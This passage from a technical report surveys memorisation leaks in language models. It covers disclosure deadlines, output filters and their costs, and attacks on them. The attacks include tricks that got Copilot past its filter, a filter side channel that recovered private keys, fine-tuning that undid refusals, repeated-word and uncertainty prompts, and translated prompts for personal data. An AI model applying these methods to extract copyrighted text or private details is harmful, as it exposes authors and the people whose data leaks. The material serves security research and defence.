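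If a developer misses the deadline for a fix, the harm from publishing the extraction prompt depends on what the model leaks. Publishing a prompt that makes it recite a famous novel does little extra damage, because anyone who wants a pirated copy has easier ways to get one. But if the model gives out private phone numbers, publication can harm the people they belong to, who had no control over the deadline.

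A developer may also object that it can't retrain a large model in 90 days, let alone 30. Researchers have allowed extra time for deep repairs before. Project Zero gave 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in the design of processors, and says it will continue to make rare exceptions. But an extension makes sense only if the repair is under way, and none of the accounts behind the table mentions a developer retraining a model in response to a report. Without a commitment to retrain, a developer could use the difficulty of retraining to justify keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. A developer that plans to retrain can add a filter in the meantime, and the researcher can say publicly that the filter is temporary.

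Another advantage of a fixed publication date is that nobody has to agree on whether the flaw has been repaired. Under Project Zero's previous rule, the date depended on that question. Silvanovich describes it as never fully settled, particularly for code that vendors run on their own servers, and says the team often had to contact a vendor several times about a single flaw. The argument could last much longer for a memorisation leak, because the developer might call it fixed once the known prompt no longer works, while the researcher wants to know whether the text is still in the weights.

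Hosted models seem to need a shorter disclosure window. Ordinary software has a patch gap, the time between when a fix is released and when users install it. A company that runs its own model has almost no gap, because a new filter can protect every customer at once, so the extra 30 days that Anthropic allows after a patch would serve little purpose. A month looks ample for a flaw like Dropbox's, but much less so for the books, where the developer has to recognise copyrighted text without blocking ordinary requests to continue a story.

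AI has strengthened the argument for haste, which is that the longer a report stays secret, the more likely it is that someone else already has the same attack. Silvanovich reports that her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers can use the same tools. Anthropic says different people now find the same flaws more often. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

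That reasoning also applies to extraction, since the repeated-word trick was already online when OpenAI received the report. Silvanovich's other point, that attackers can now study a patch and build an exploit almost immediately, applies less well to hosted models. The developer doesn't release the new filter, so outsiders have to probe it with prompts, though Dropbox managed that within days.

The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that much shorter deadlines might force them to put its reports ahead of more serious flaws from people who set no date, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero responded by shortening the window in stages. Short deadlines could also lead to narrow fixes for memorisation leaks. A developer with 30 days has good reason to choose a fix it can finish in that time, which will usually be a filter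 for the reported prompt. Once the paper is published and the prompt no longer extracts the data, the developer is under much less pressure to do anything more.

Anthropic allows more time for less serious flaws. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it affects how much harm an attacker can do but not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. Severity is also hard to apply to leaks of memorised text because developers disagree about how serious they are. Microsoft would rate the recitation of public text as low severity, however much it mattered to the text's author. When a maintainer disputes the severity of a flaw, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view, so maintainers can influence how long they have to respond.

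For open-weight models, researchers have no obvious date to wait for, because old copies will never become safe. Once hosting companies have had time to act, further secrecy mostly keeps other users from learning about a flaw in a model they are running. Researchers could follow Project Zero's 2025 trial and announce early that a flaw exists while withholding the details. With language models, even that announcement needs care, because a few words can give away an attack such as asking a chatbot to repeat one word forever.

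## Can a filter stop memorised text from coming out?

Short deadlines make developers more likely to use filters. A filter's usefulness depends on how much memorised text it catches and how much other text it blocks by mistake.

### Checking the prompt

An input filter checks each prompt against a rule. The rule may be a simple pattern, such as one token repeated more than a set number of times, which takes almost no compute to check.

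A filter that looks for a simple pattern can't catch an ordinary request to continue a novel. *SHIELD* (2024) tested a defence that refuses requests for copyrighted text and reported that models produced significantly less of it. The study also found that models sometimes withheld public-domain text, so a good filter needs to identify which works are still in copyright.

A developer can also instruct the model not to copy, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, tried such an instruction on a model they had trained on New York Times articles. The longest passage it copied was 542 characters, the same length as without the instruction.

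### Checking the answer

An output filter compares what the model writes with an index of protected text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one called MemFree, which works like this:

1. The developer cuts the protected text into overlapping sequences of ten tokens and adds them to an index.
2. Whenever the model proposes a token, the software looks up the sequence formed by that token and the nine before it.
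3. If the index contains the sequence, the software rejects the token and tries the model's next choice, until one passes.

Other filters stop the reply when they find a match, or check the finished answer and withhold it.

MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that doesn't store the text itself. Several hash functions turn each sequence into positions in a long row of bits, and the software sets those bits to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks the same positions. A single 0 proves that the sequence isn't in the index. If every bit is 1, the sequence is probably there, although other entries may have set those bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an indexed sequence, but it sometimes flags an innocent one. The space it needs is

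bits per sequence = −ln(false-alarm rate) ÷ (ln 2)²

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the filter needs about 9.6 bits for each sequence it stores, however long the sequences are. An index of the Pile, a training collection of about 800 gigabytes, would take 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out sequences that occurred fewer than ten times, which a model is less likely to memorise. One processor core could look up 10,000 sequences in 50 milliseconds, and a 50-token reply needed 42 lookups on average, so users would not notice a delay.

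### One changed word in forty

Suppose a filter blocks any match of 50 tokens, and a model reproduces a 400-token passage but changes every 40th word. If each word is one token, the longest exact run is 39 tokens, so the filter finds no match and the user receives 390 of the 400 tokens unchanged. The measure that Ahmed and colleagues used for books would join these runs and count the passage as extracted.

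Blocking shorter matches would stop this copy, but not one with more frequent changes. A filter that blocks n-token matches lets through a copy in which every nth token differs, so the share of the passage that can escape is

(n − 1) ÷ n

A 50-token filter could let 98 per cent of a memorised passage through, and a ten-token filter could let through 90 per cent. Even a three-token filter could let two-thirds through, and it would block a lot of ordinary English, because most three-word phrases have appeared somewhere before.

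A filter like MemFree can produce these changes without an attacker planning them. It replaces the token that would complete a match, and the model can then return to the memorised passage.

### A filter that blocked exact copies

Ippolito and colleagues tested the MemFree filter on GPT-Neo 6B, using passages from the model's training data. The model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four occurred too rarely to be in the filter's index. By the usual definition of memorisation, the filter almost eliminated the leak.

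Many of the filtered replies were still close to the original. Most needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens to match it. The model often made a small change, such as writing "&" for "and", misspelling a word or adding a space, and then carried on with the passage. Exact matching also undercounts memorised passages when there is no filter. In the worst case, including near-copies doubled the number of passages a model appeared to have memorised.

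The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code as the user types. Its optional filter withheld suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When the researchers gave Copilot the start of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, it did not complete the function. They then put the comment symbol of another programming language in front of each line, and Copilot produced the whole function with the same symbol on every line. Translating the variable names into French also got past the filter.

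Copilot's output sometimes got past the filter without any such trick, because its capitalisation or spacing differed from the original. GitHub said the filter ignored spacing, so the researchers suspected that it treated tabs and spaces differently. Before submitting their paper for publication, they sent it to researchers at GitHub and OpenAI, whose model Copilot used.

MemFree also blocked harmless text, including the names of several American laws and the word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which counted as a match because it is at least ten tokens long. When Ippolito and colleagues checked the correct answers to standard language tests, 87 per cent of the summaries of scientific papers contained at least one indexed sequence, even though only 1.4 per cent of the sequences in those summaries were indexed. Long texts give a filter many chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate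 of 1 per cent, a text containing 100 sequences has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm matters little if the filter changes one token, but a filter that withheld the whole answer would be unusable.

Results were worse in other languages. In one Russian test, 43 per cent of the sequences were in the index. GPT-Neo's vocabulary comes from English and splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a common phrase.

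### Rewriting the answer or mixing two models

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove near-copies by rewriting the answer. Their method, BloomScrub, indexes every 25-character stretch of the protected text and merges overlapping matches into longer quotations. If a quotation exceeds a set limit, a second language model rewrites the answer, and the software checks it again. If the quotation remains after several rewrites, the system can refuse to answer. The software ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, which defeats the simplest ways around MemFree.

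Without protection, about 20 per cent of the test model's replies contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. BloomScrub reduced this almost to zero. On the New York Times articles, the longest exact overlap with the true continuation fell from 542 characters to 73 with MemFree and 54 with BloomScrub. MemFree's output also stayed closer to the original overall than BloomScrub's. In one sentence about a hurricane, MemFree only removed the "ed" from "forecasted" and added a space.

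BloomScrub had almost no effect on how well the model answered factual questions about the articles. But each rewrite requires more computation by a language model, and users see nothing until the answer is finished. A 50-character limit on quotations would also flag long names such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters. When Zhang and colleagues made the system refuse any answer with a quotation over that limit, these quotations disappeared, but the average relevance of its replies to the New York Times prompts fell from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5. They acknowledge that BloomScrub does not guarantee protection against paraphrase.

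He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, avoid the need for an index of protected text. They run the main model beside a small "safe" model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and combine their probabilities for each possible token:

combined probability ∝ (safe model's probability)^w × (main model's probability)^(1 − w)

The weight w rises when the two models' predictions differ sharply, which often means that the main model is reproducing memorised text. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the main model gives the memorised one a probability of 99 per cent while the safe model gives it 1 per cent. If w is one half, the two words become equally likely. The main model alone would have a 61 per cent chance of producing 50 such memorised words in a row, compared with about one in 10¹⁵ for the combined model.

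A budget limits how far the whole reply may depart from what the safe model would write. The software carries unused budget over to later tokens. It starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorised, because copying tends to begin early in a reply.

He and colleagues compared their method with others on six pairs of models. They looked for settings that removed at least 75 per cent of the excess copying, which is how much more the main model copied than the safe one. R-CAD, another method in the table, finds a protected passage and makes the model less likely to use words from it. The last three columns are for one pair, whose main model is Llama 3.1 70B.

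| Method | Pairs that reached 75% | Factual claims supported | Fluency (out of 5) | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to copy | 0 of 6 | – | – | 1.0× |
| MemFree | 1 of 6 | 37% | 3.2 | 1.0× |
| R-CAD | 4 of 6 | 37% | 3.4 | 2.0× |
| Anchored Decoding | 6 of 6 | 53% | 4.0 | 1.1× |

The comparison is probably unfair to MemFree. In this test, its index held only the one passage that the software retrieved for each prompt, whereas Ippolito and colleagues had indexed repeated sequences from the whole training set. If the software retrieved the wrong passage, the index didn't contain the text that MemFree needed to block.

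He and colleagues prove that the reply stays within its budget, but not that it contains no memorised text. A short secret could fit within that budget. Ten digits that look random to the safe model use about 23 units (10 × ln 10), and a 200-token reply has 200 units if the allowance is one per token, which is within the range they tested. The method therefore seems better suited to protecting novels than phone numbers.

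### What a blocked answer gives away

A filter that blocks every match with its index also lets outsiders test what the index contains. If the model outputs a sequence long enough for the filter to check, that sequence can't be in the index. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this to develop a method for finding out what the index contains.

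To test whether a sentence is in the filter's index, an attacker writes it several times in a row but leaves the last word off the final copy. A capable model will nearly always complete the pattern. If it doesn't, the filter has probably blocked the word because the sentence is in the index.

The researchers used this idea to estimate when GitHub had collected Copilot's training data. They tested code from each period of a popular programming library whose changes are all dated. With the filter on, Copilot could produce all the tested code from after October 2021 but often failed on older code, so they concluded that GitHub had collected the data that month. The change was visible even though they did not know exactly how the filter worked and it probably made some false matches.

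A second experiment recovered secrets that the model had never memorised. The researchers simulated a MemFree-style filter for GPT-Neo and added 1,000 private keys, long random codes that can give access to a server, to the filter's index. The model had not trained on these keys. The attack started from the standard first line of a private key file, tested possible tokens one at a time and kept those that the filter blocked. It recovered about 90 per cent of the keys, with an average of around 340,000 queries for the larger models.

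A developer would probably notice that many queries and could limit them. The attack also depends on the index containing secrets. Ippolito and colleagues' shortcut of indexing only text that occurs at least ten times would have left out a key that appeared once, but then the filter could not have blocked that key if the model had memorised it. An attacker would learn much less from an index of published novels, because it would reveal only which novels the developer chose to protect.

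### The filters companies run now

GitHub introduced its blocking option in June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) acknowledged that blocking did not suit every user and announced a feature to show where matching code came from. Copilot now compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1 per cent of suggestions. The index leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Repeating Debenedetti and colleagues' test today might therefore reveal the date of the last refresh instead of the age of the training data.

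Users can choose to allow matches and see their source and licence. GitHub notes that some Copilot products can't block matches. Businesses have a financial reason to use the filter, because GitHub promises to cover certain legal claims against customers who turn it on. GitHub later extended this promise to some uses of the feature that shows sources.

Microsoft sells a filter that other companies can add to their AI products. According to Microsoft, it covers four categories of text: song lyrics, news, recipes and selected web content (the medical site WebMD). It flags more than 11 words of lyrics, or more than 200 characters that match or closely resemble a news article, and the customer decides whether to block or revise the answer. The filter has no category for novels, so a chatbot that relies on it might still reproduce text from Harry Potter. A separate filter for code covers only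 code that was on GitHub by 6 April 2023.

Google's Gemini models can stop partway through a reply and return the code "RECITATION". Google Cloud's *FinishReason* says this code means the response was "flagged for unauthorized citations". Google's developer forum contains many complaints about false alarms. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas could not translate pages from their own website because the filter cited that website as the source. In *finishReason*, the developer of a legal assistant that uses Gemini 3 Flash says replies break off while the model analyses users' own contracts and court reports. In *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a user traced the problem to noisy recordings, where a long "na na na" in the transcript triggered the filter.

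These complaints show that false alarms happen but not how often, since people whose requests work have no reason to post. Attackers can also use the suggested remedies. Halas learned that nobody could switch the check off but that a higher temperature might help, and another user found that repeating a blocked request sometimes worked. Ahmed and colleagues could sometimes send hundreds of requests to continue a book before a copyright filter intervened, if one did at all.

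### Where a filter is enough

The case for filters is still strong, mainly because a developer can add or widen one within days, as OpenAI did after Dropbox's report. Even if someone later finds a way around the filter, it protects people until then.

Most users also never try to evade a filter. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes evidence from several news organisations' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim recitation, about one in 830,000. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates. The publishers also sent non-public models and API-only configurations more than 250 million prompts designed to extract text, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works at issue.

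Those figures don't show how much filters contributed. Recitation may be rare because ChatGPT refuses, because a filter blocks it or because few people ask for old news articles word for word. The figures do suggest that accidental recitation is usually short, since the longest passages had 29 and 43 words. A 50-token filter might miss the 29-word passage.

Evading a filter can also make extraction less effective. Ippolito and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 the openings of 77 novels, and it continued seven of them almost word for word. When they typed the openings in capitals, which would get the output past a case-sensitive filter, it continued none. It still continued five when the openings were in lower case, so an attacker who tried several disguises would still get most of the text. But the attacker has to know that there is a filter and use queries to find a way round it.

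For published text, a good filter can be enough to prevent most of the practical harm. The developer can obtain and index a book without exposing a secret, and the author loses little if an occasional sentence gets through. A filter also stops programmers from accidentally copying long pieces of licensed code, which is what GitHub designed its filter to do.

A filter is much less useful for a private phone number or home address. Both are far shorter than 50 tokens or 150 characters, so these filters would not block them. A filter could block anything that looks like a phone number, but it would also withhold the numbers of shops and surgeries that people ask for every day. Adding a private number to the filter's index could help an attacker confirm it.

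None of these methods protects downloaded weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the filter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) argues that better output filters might not solve the underlying problem even for production models, because the books remain encoded in the weights.

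## Is the text still in the model after the model refuses to recite it?

Unlike a filter, alignment training changes the model's weights, so it could erase a memorised passage while teaching the model to refuse requests for it. Researchers have tested this by training models to stop refusing and checking whether they then recite the passage.

They do this by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning as a service so customers can adapt a model to their own work. The customer uploads examples and gets a separate version of the model with adjusted weights.

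### Training the refusal away

After the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's service and only 1,000 example passages to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue a user's text instead of answering like a chatbot. The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The researchers then gave each model 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and counted the replies that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from their collection of web text.

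The researchers tried two sets of examples, one from the Pile and one of passages that ChatGPT had already leaked. The table gives the share of replies that contained memorised text.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on the Pile | After training on leaked passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

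The researchers did not count text that appeared in the fine-tuning examples. The models never repeated the leaked passages they were fine-tuned on anyway, so they must have learned the recited text before fine-tuning.

The 23.7 per cent figure probably overstates how often GPT-3.5 would have leaked without alignment training. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, produced memorised text in only 4.8 per cent of its replies. Training on memorised passages probably teaches a model to favour recitation, as well as undoing its conversational training.

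A more direct test used leaked passages that the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning data. When given the start of a passage, the fine-tuned models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly more than 75 per cent of the time. In a similar test before fine-tuning, ChatGPT did so 3.5 per cent of the time. For excerpts from published books the figure was about 4 per cent, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data. Personal details appeared much less often than under the repeated-word attack, with fine-tuned GPT-3.5 giving phone numbers or email addresses in three replies.

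Meta released Llama 2 both with and without alignment training, which allows a comparison that isn't possible with OpenAI's models. The version without alignment training produced memorised text in 9.6 per cent of its replies, against 3.7 per cent for the chat version after the more effective fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the chat version holds more text that is hard to extract. Alignment training may also have erased some of it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

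### Bringing back novels from their plots

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* goes further by using prompts that contain no passages from the books. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1 to expand a plot summary into a few hundred words of prose, as a writing assistant might. They gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books and generated 100 attempts at each passage. The fine-tuning data came from the same author's other works for 30 of the books, and only from Haruki Murakami's works for the other 51, which were by 32 authors.

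The researchers measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall in passages of at least five words matching any of the attempts. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4 per cent, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35 per cent on books by the same author and 49 per cent on books by authors other than Murakami. The longest match exceeded 460 words. GPT-4o reproduced Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* most completely, with matches of more than 50 words covering 69 per cent of the book.

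To find out what brought the text back, the researchers varied the fine-tuning data and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but machine-written stories had much less effect. The researchers think this is because the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in their first phase of training, and training again on familiar text reactivates what they learned then.

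The experiment on Llama 3.1 405B bears most directly on alignment, because Meta published the model's weights from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Coverage reached 92 per cent before that training. Afterwards it was between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning text was all in English. If coverage is a fair measure of memory, most of what instruction training seemed to have removed was still in the model.

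### How much of the coverage is memory?

In a critical note of September 2026, Cooper doubts that the text is still in the model, although the long passages are not in dispute. Apart from the very short matches, Cooper's main objection is that the summaries may leak the answer. If a summary mentions that Frodo and Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a capable model may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and those eight words count as memorised if the novel also contains them.

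The researchers removed any run of five words that a match shared with the summary, but this example has no such run. According to Cooper, the released code also prompted GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no single attempt at a passage matched it for more than 20 words.

Cooper also complained that the paper did not break coverage down by run length, but the current version does. In the tests with Murakami's novels, 77 per cent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying the latter share by the average coverage suggests that long runs made up roughly 3 per cent of a typical book. *Coraline* is a striking exception, so its result is weak evidence about most novels.

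The current version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. When the researchers compared the text their fine-tuned models wrote for one book with an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11 per cent, more than GPT-4o scored on the right books before fine-tuning. Part of the increase therefore seems to come from the models learning to write more like novelists.

This test can't measure leakage from the summaries because the summaries described a different book. Cooper would prefer to run the whole procedure on novels published after the models' training. The models could not have memorised those, so any coverage would come from the summaries or from chance. A separate test in the paper showed almost no correlation between how closely a summary followed a passage and the length of the longest match. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the long matches, but it could still explain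 an unknown number of the short ones.

Better evidence against leakage comes from matches to passages the summary didn't describe, since a summary is unlikely to supply the exact words of those passages. Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 40 per cent came from a different part of the book than the one summarised. Summaries of 23 different passages in Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* produced the same excerpt.

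Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost over $11,000, and notes that anyone repeating them needs a copy of each book to write the summaries. These requirements make the method an impractical way to obtain a novel, but they don't affect whether the model's weights contain the text.

### Old memory or new learning?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could have put the text in the model. Both studies guarded against this by keeping the target text out of the fine-tuning data. The tests that used Murakami's novels are more convincing on this point than those that used other books by the target author. Essayists and short-story writers often reprint their work, so their other books could contain some of the target text, but Murakami's novels could not have taught a model several hundred consecutive words of another writer's book.

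A long match is close to conclusive evidence that the text is still in the model. Short matches need more controls, because a model can learn a style from the fine-tuning data and then produce the same phrase as the author by chance. Testing the same fine-tuned model on books it could not have seen would show how often this happens. So would fine-tuning a second model that never trained on the target books, although nobody outside the company can be sure which books a commercial model was trained on.

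The Woolf experiment shows that the fine-tuning text need not be in copyright or come from the author whose book the model then recites. It is harder to interpret because Woolf's novels differ from the machine-written stories in quality as well as familiarity, and Cooper suggests that literary prose may just make a model better at turning summaries into book-like sentences. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the machine-written stories raised coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent, but the longest match from a single attempt stayed at 18 words. That looks more like a change of style than recall of memorised text.

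A negative result is much harder to trust, because it depends on which examples the tester trains the model on. GPT-3.5 leaked more than twice as often after training on one set of 1,000 passages as on the other. A tester who had tried only the less effective set would have underestimated how much the model had memorized. It is even harder to tell whether a model remembered a text or newly learned it when a developer has deleted the text from the model and a tester then trains the model on related material.

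### Why a repeated word confuses a model

Fine-tuning shows that memorised text can survive alignment training, but not why a prompt of one repeated word could release it. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to a mechanism called an attention sink.

In each layer of a language model, every token has attention weights that add up to one and determine how much it draws on itself and on the tokens before it. Models usually put a large share of this weight on the first token, whatever it is. This seems to help them write fluently, because weight that isn't useful on other tokens can be put there harmlessly.

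In Llama 2, the first layer identifies the first token indirectly. Its components attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, and this distinguishes it from later tokens. One or two neurons in the next layer then give that token very large values, which attract attention in later layers.

A long run of one word defeats this method, because each copy finds almost nothing around it except more copies. Suppose a prompt has k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of a word. If a layer spread its attention evenly, the ordinary tokens would receive

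share of attention = k ÷ (k + n)

With ten ordinary tokens and 1,000 copies, that is about 1 per cent. Yona and colleagues proved that as n grows without limit, the model's internal representation of the last copy approaches its representation of the word alone. The layer then marks the copies as first tokens too. In practice, this took about 1,000 repetitions in Llama 2 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. The result is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues suspected, that long repetition works like the marker between documents.

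Yona and colleagues also found groups of tokens that the first layer treats alike. Combining tokens from one group had the same effect without exact repetition, so a filter for repeated words would miss these prompts. This might help explain why Dropbox's repeated pairs worked, though GPT-3.5's weights aren't public and its layers may behave differently.

The proposed repair changes the model instead of checking the prompt. It holds the responsible neuron at its normal value everywhere except at the first token, so repeated words can no longer trigger it. With the repair, Llama 1 kept repeating "company" as instructed. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points in each of the three models tested, although Mistral 7B did slightly worse on all five.

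Yona and colleagues say they don't know how a disturbed attention sink causes a model to output training data, and their example from the open model Pythia 12B paraphrases a web page rather than copying it. They acknowledge that some words never trigger the problem in Llama 2, and that the repair does not fully remove the weakness.

### Leaks that follow uncertainty

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked at what happens just before memorised text appears. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy:

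H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, H is zero. If it splits the probability equally among 1,024 tokens, H is 10 bits.

Researchers sent 500 repeated-word prompts to Llama 2 70B. The model stopped repeating the word in 78 per cent of cases and usually wrote something meaningless instead. When memorised text appeared, entropy had first risen sharply and stayed high for several tokens. Repeated words seldom make this model leak, so there are few examples of this pattern. The researchers consider high entropy necessary but not sufficient for such a leak.

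The researchers then used a search program to construct prompts that kept the model uncertain. The table shows how often different prompts extracted at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text from three older open models that had no alignment training.

| Prompt | Llama 2 70B | Llama 1 65B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Snippets of Wikipedia | 8.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
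| Random tokens | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompts designed to cause uncertainty | 22.2% | 16.0% | 6.0% |

Random tokens did about half as well as the designed prompts on Llama 2, which means much of the effect doesn't require a careful search for prompts. Meta has not published the training data for its Llama models, so Ko and colleagues had to look for matches in public collections.

Chat models were more resistant. The researchers first fine-tuned three of them on questions paired with wrong answers, which weakened their alignment and made their predictions less certain. The designed prompts then extracted exact matches in 2.8 to 6.0 per cent of attempts. The most often quoted figure for these models, 18.8 per cent for Llama 3 Instruct 70B, also counts passages in which up to ten of the 50 tokens differ. The extracted passages are unlikely to have come from the unrelated fine-tuning data,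 which is further evidence that the models had memorised them earlier.

### Does repairing the trigger remove the text?

The repair by Yona and colleagues changes only how one neuron responds at certain positions, and is not aimed at stored text. Benchmark scores stayed steady, including on a broad test of knowledge, so they give no sign that the model forgot anything. The most direct test would be whether a repaired model still completes memorised passages when given their openings, but the researchers do not report this.

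Results from Ko and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 would still leak training text after a repair that stopped every leak from repeated words. On Llama 2 70B, repeated words extracted training text in one attempt out of 500, while snippets of Wikipedia did so in 43, so the repair would have made almost no difference to that model's total. Yona and colleagues worked on the 7B version, so this is an inference from one size of the model to another, but the snippets don't rely on repetition at either size.

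The repair is still better than a filter for repeated words. It should stop combinations of tokens that the filter would miss, and a hosting company could apply it without inspecting anyone's prompts. It also stays in place when someone downloads the repaired model, unless that person deliberately reverses it. For ChatGPT, where repetition made leaks about 150 times as common, a similar repair might have prevented much more leakage than it would in Llama 2. Nobody has tested whether the leak through fine-tuning depends on the same neurons. If it doesn't, the repair would not have affected that leak.

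### The same secret in another language

Refusals could also fail when a request is in a language that the developer didn't cover in alignment training. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about this risk in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They took English web text that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, translated it into Italian, Spanish, French and German, and asked small open models to continue it.

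When prompted with a translation, the models sometimes produced the correct personal detail, even though a search for a sample of the translations found no sign that they had ever been online. Translated prompts recovered a larger share of a model's English leaks when the model was more capable in several languages. Close wording mattered more than language, and leaks fell sharply when the prompt lost the original wording, even if it stayed in English.

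Nazare and colleagues show that memorised details can be extracted in languages where the model probably never saw them, so a developer who tests refusals only in English could miss a leak. They did not test whether translation gets past a refusal. An output filter has an advantage across languages because a phone number is the same in all of them.

### What is missing for the newest closed models

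The commercial models in the fine-tuning studies are now old. Nasr and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024, and the newest closed models in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither study fine-tuned a Claude model. Ko and colleagues needed access to the weights to design their prompts, so they did not try those prompts on ChatGPT or Gemini.

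The older results make it likely that newer models also contain text they refuse to recite, because their developers still rely on alignment training, but the results don't show how much. A newer model might have memorised less, or its refusals might be harder to train away. Nasr and colleagues thought their fine-tuning attack would be hard to stop without significant changes to the fine-tuning service. A company could make such changes by, for example, checking customers' training examples or the output of their fine-tuned models. These checks would keep customers from extracting the text but leave it in the model, and they would also prevent outsiders from using the attack to test for memorised text. The developers could still run the test themselves, since they have the weights from before and after alignment training.

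## Can memorised text be removed from a model's weights?

A model can refuse to output memorised text that is still in its weights, so a developer that wants to remove the text has to change what the model has learned. The most reliable way is to train a new model without the text. Developers can also train models in ways that make memorisation less likely. Unlearning, which alters a finished model, takes the least computing, but in most tests so far it has hidden information without removing it.

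### Training again without the data

Nobody can locate a passage inside a model and delete it. Bogen and colleagues explain that removing one usually means deleting it from the training data and training a new model.

Retraining a model to remove one short text takes a huge amount of computation for a tiny change in the data. Google trained Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, on 13 trillion tokens. Leaving out a web page of 1,000 tokens, one part in 13 billion of that data, would mean processing all the rest again. Thousands of people might ask for deletions, so a developer would probably collect their requests and retrain occasionally, and people would have to wait for the next retraining.

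Developers can reduce the amount of retraining needed if they plan for deletion. For example, a developer could split the data into ten parts, train a model on each and average their predictions. To delete a page, the developer would then retrain only one of the ten models. Bogen and colleagues say methods of this type offer the same guarantee as full retraining, but in this example each model would learn from only a tenth of the data. Other methods adjust the existing weights and come with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model. Nearly all of these were designed for models that sort things into fixed categories, and they don't transfer easily to models that write text.

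Anthropic has tried building removable parts into a language model with a method called GRAM. It adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each category of knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Training text from a category updates only that category's module, which the developer can later remove. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model. The developer also has to choose the categories before training, so GRAM would not help an author whose novel had not been assigned to one.

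Even full retraining without a text can fail to remove it if copies remain elsewhere in the data. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) discusses earlier work that compared models trained with and without a particular example. Removing one copy of a much-repeated text should make little difference. A famous novel may be in several pirated collections, with long quotations in reviews and study guides, so the developer would have to find those too. Many will differ slightly from the original, and a search for exact matches would miss them, as an exact-match output filter does. A private phone number that appears on only one page is much easier to remove by retraining.

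### Making memorisation less likely

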